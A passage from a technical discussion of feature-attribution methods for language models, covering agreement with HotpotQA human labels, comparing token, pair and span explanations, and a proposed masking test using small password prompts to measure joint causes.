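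This dataset can reveal a preference for early or late copies, but not whether a method credits all the copies. Kamp and colleagues looked only at the top-scoring token. A method that picked one of the three sentences at random and gave the others nothing would seem unbiased, because its choices would even out over many texts. If random starting values decide which copy ABO credits, as the one-head model predicts, ABO would also seem unbiased.

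### Agreement with human labels

HotpotQA provides joint causes in more natural text. People have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and Kang and colleagues used these labels to test SPEX. For the r most important sets that a method finds, they calculate

Recovery@r = (1/r) Σ |labelled sentences in set i| / |sentences in set i|

With r = 10, SPEX had a higher recovery rate than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of training masks. The other two methods scored sets of up to three sentences, which should be enough because no question requires more than three. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important set of three was the three labelled sentences.

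The average is weaker evidence about interactions than the example is, because a set containing a single labelled sentence gets full marks. Suppose a question has two labelled sentences, A and B. Only the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} get full marks. If the other seven of the ten places go to sets that contain A, B and one unlabelled sentence, the result is (3 + 7 × ⅔)/10 = 0.77, the maximum for sets of up to three sentences. Replacing {A, B} with another such set lowers the result to 0.73. Including the pair, which is the actual joint cause, therefore raises the result by only about 0.03.

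Human labels also don't establish what the model used. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which identify what influenced the model. A model may know an answer from its training or guess it from one of the two passages. The labels can also leave out a second sentence that states the same fact, so a method that correctly credits that sentence loses points. People also don't fully agree on the labels. In the six *ERASER* datasets with agreement figures, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

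Agreement is still some evidence when the labels and the explanation come from independent sources. SPEX uses only the model's outputs, not the labels, and 128 sentences can form 341,376 sets of three. Finding the labelled set by accident is very unlikely, so the model probably combined the three sentences in that example. When a method disagrees with the labels, it is harder to say whether the method or the assumption about the model is wrong. Masking the labelled sentences separately and together would help to decide which.

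### Comparing tokens, pairs and spans

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. In a fact-checking example, the important single tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A pair can show that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence, which a list of single tokens doesn't. The thesis includes a framework for evaluating all three types together, which Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein first released as a preprint in 2024.

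The types are hard to compare by deletion alone, so a common framework is useful. Three tokens, three pairs of tokens and three pairs of spans can cover very different amounts of text, and removing more text usually changes the output more. Fixing the number of removed tokens, as Huang and Chan do on average for single scores, would make the comparison fairer.

Removing all the highlighted words would also fail to show what the pairs add. If one explanation lists "never" and "fails" separately and another lists them as a pair, removing both words has the same effect for both explanations. The pair is more informative only if it helps to predict what happens when someone removes one word and keeps the other. Testing predictions of the output on new masks, as SPEX does with R², can measure this. Explanations based on span pairs would first need a rule for turning their scores into predictions.

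### A test with three small prompts

A more decisive test would use prompts whose joint causes are simple enough to confirm with a few runs. The version below is a proposal, and its predictions come from the idealised pairs and the one-head model, not from experiments. All the prompts ask for the password to the zone of Hagazin and contain two messages within irrelevant text:

- **Two halves:** one message gives the first half of the password as "Yin" and the other gives the second half as "Vor".
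- **Two copies:** both messages give the password as "Yin".
- **Cancellation:** the first message gives the password as "Yin", and a later one says that this password is no longer valid.

The experimenter keeps the question and the irrelevant text, and masks neither message, each one separately, or both. The target is the probability of the complete password "YinVor" in the first prompt and of "Yin" in the other two. If the model reads the prompts as intended, the results should be close to these:

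| Prompt | Neither message kept | First kept | Second kept | Both kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two copies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The experimenter should count only prompts where the model shows the intended pattern, since it might ignore the cancellation or fail to join the halves, and should report how many prompts failed this check. For prompts with two copies of the password, it would help to change the second copy to "Vin" and see which password the model gives. Zhang and colleagues found that models consistently chose the first of three contradictory passwords. A model that does this may also rely mainly on the first of two identical copies, in which case a map that scores that copy higher would be defensible.

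The interaction between the messages for the two halves of the password depends on the scale. Suppose each half has a probability of 0.9 with its message and 0.01 without it. The complete password then has a probability of 0.81 with both messages, 0.009 with one and 0.0001 with neither, so the interaction is about +0.79 on the probability scale. On the logarithmic scale it is exactly zero, because the log-probability of the password is the sum of the log-probabilities of its halves. The same prompt is therefore a complementary case on the probability scale and an additive one on the logarithmic scale. ABO would give the same map for both, because it always optimises the log-probability.

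The methods should score the two messages as follows:

| Method | Two halves | Two copies | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| Shapley value or linear surrogate | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and −½ |
| ABO | Both high | One high, one low | First high, second low |
| JoPA | At least one half | Both copies | The cancellation |
| Möbius coefficients | 0, 0 and +1 for the pair | 1, 1 and −1 for the pair | 1, 0 and −1 for the pair |

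JoPA explains the response the model gave, so in the last prompt it searches for text whose removal makes the model stop rejecting the password. The copies and the cancellation have the same pair score, so a list of interactions must also include the separate effect of each member of the pair to distinguish them. ABO would lower the cancellation's bias because attention to it makes "Yin" less probable. But the penalty also lowers the biases of irrelevant sentences, so the map might not show that the cancellation opposed the answer.

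To score the methods, someone could guess the kind of prompt from the two messages' scores alone. A fourth kind of prompt should serve as a control, with the password in a third message and irrelevant sentences in place of the other two. If all four kinds are equally common and there is no noise, at most 75% of guesses can be correct with leave-one-out, because it gives zeros for both the copies and the control. The maximum is also 75% with the Shapley value, which gives the halves and the copies the same scores, and 100% with the Möbius coefficients.

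ABO could reach 87.5% in a single run if chance decides which copy gets the high score. When the second copy scores high and the first scores low, the scores can't come from a cancellation, so half of the prompts with copies are recognisable. Running ABO from several random starts would make nearly all of them recognisable. If ABO always favours the first copy, or gives both copies high scores, it reaches 75%. ABO could therefore do better on these prompts than the older single-score methods because its choice between copies is unstable.

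With 25 prompts of each kind, the masks would take 400 runs. Ten random starts of ABO for each prompt would take between 50,000 and 200,000 optimisation steps, so a first version of the test could use prompts of only a few hundred tokens.
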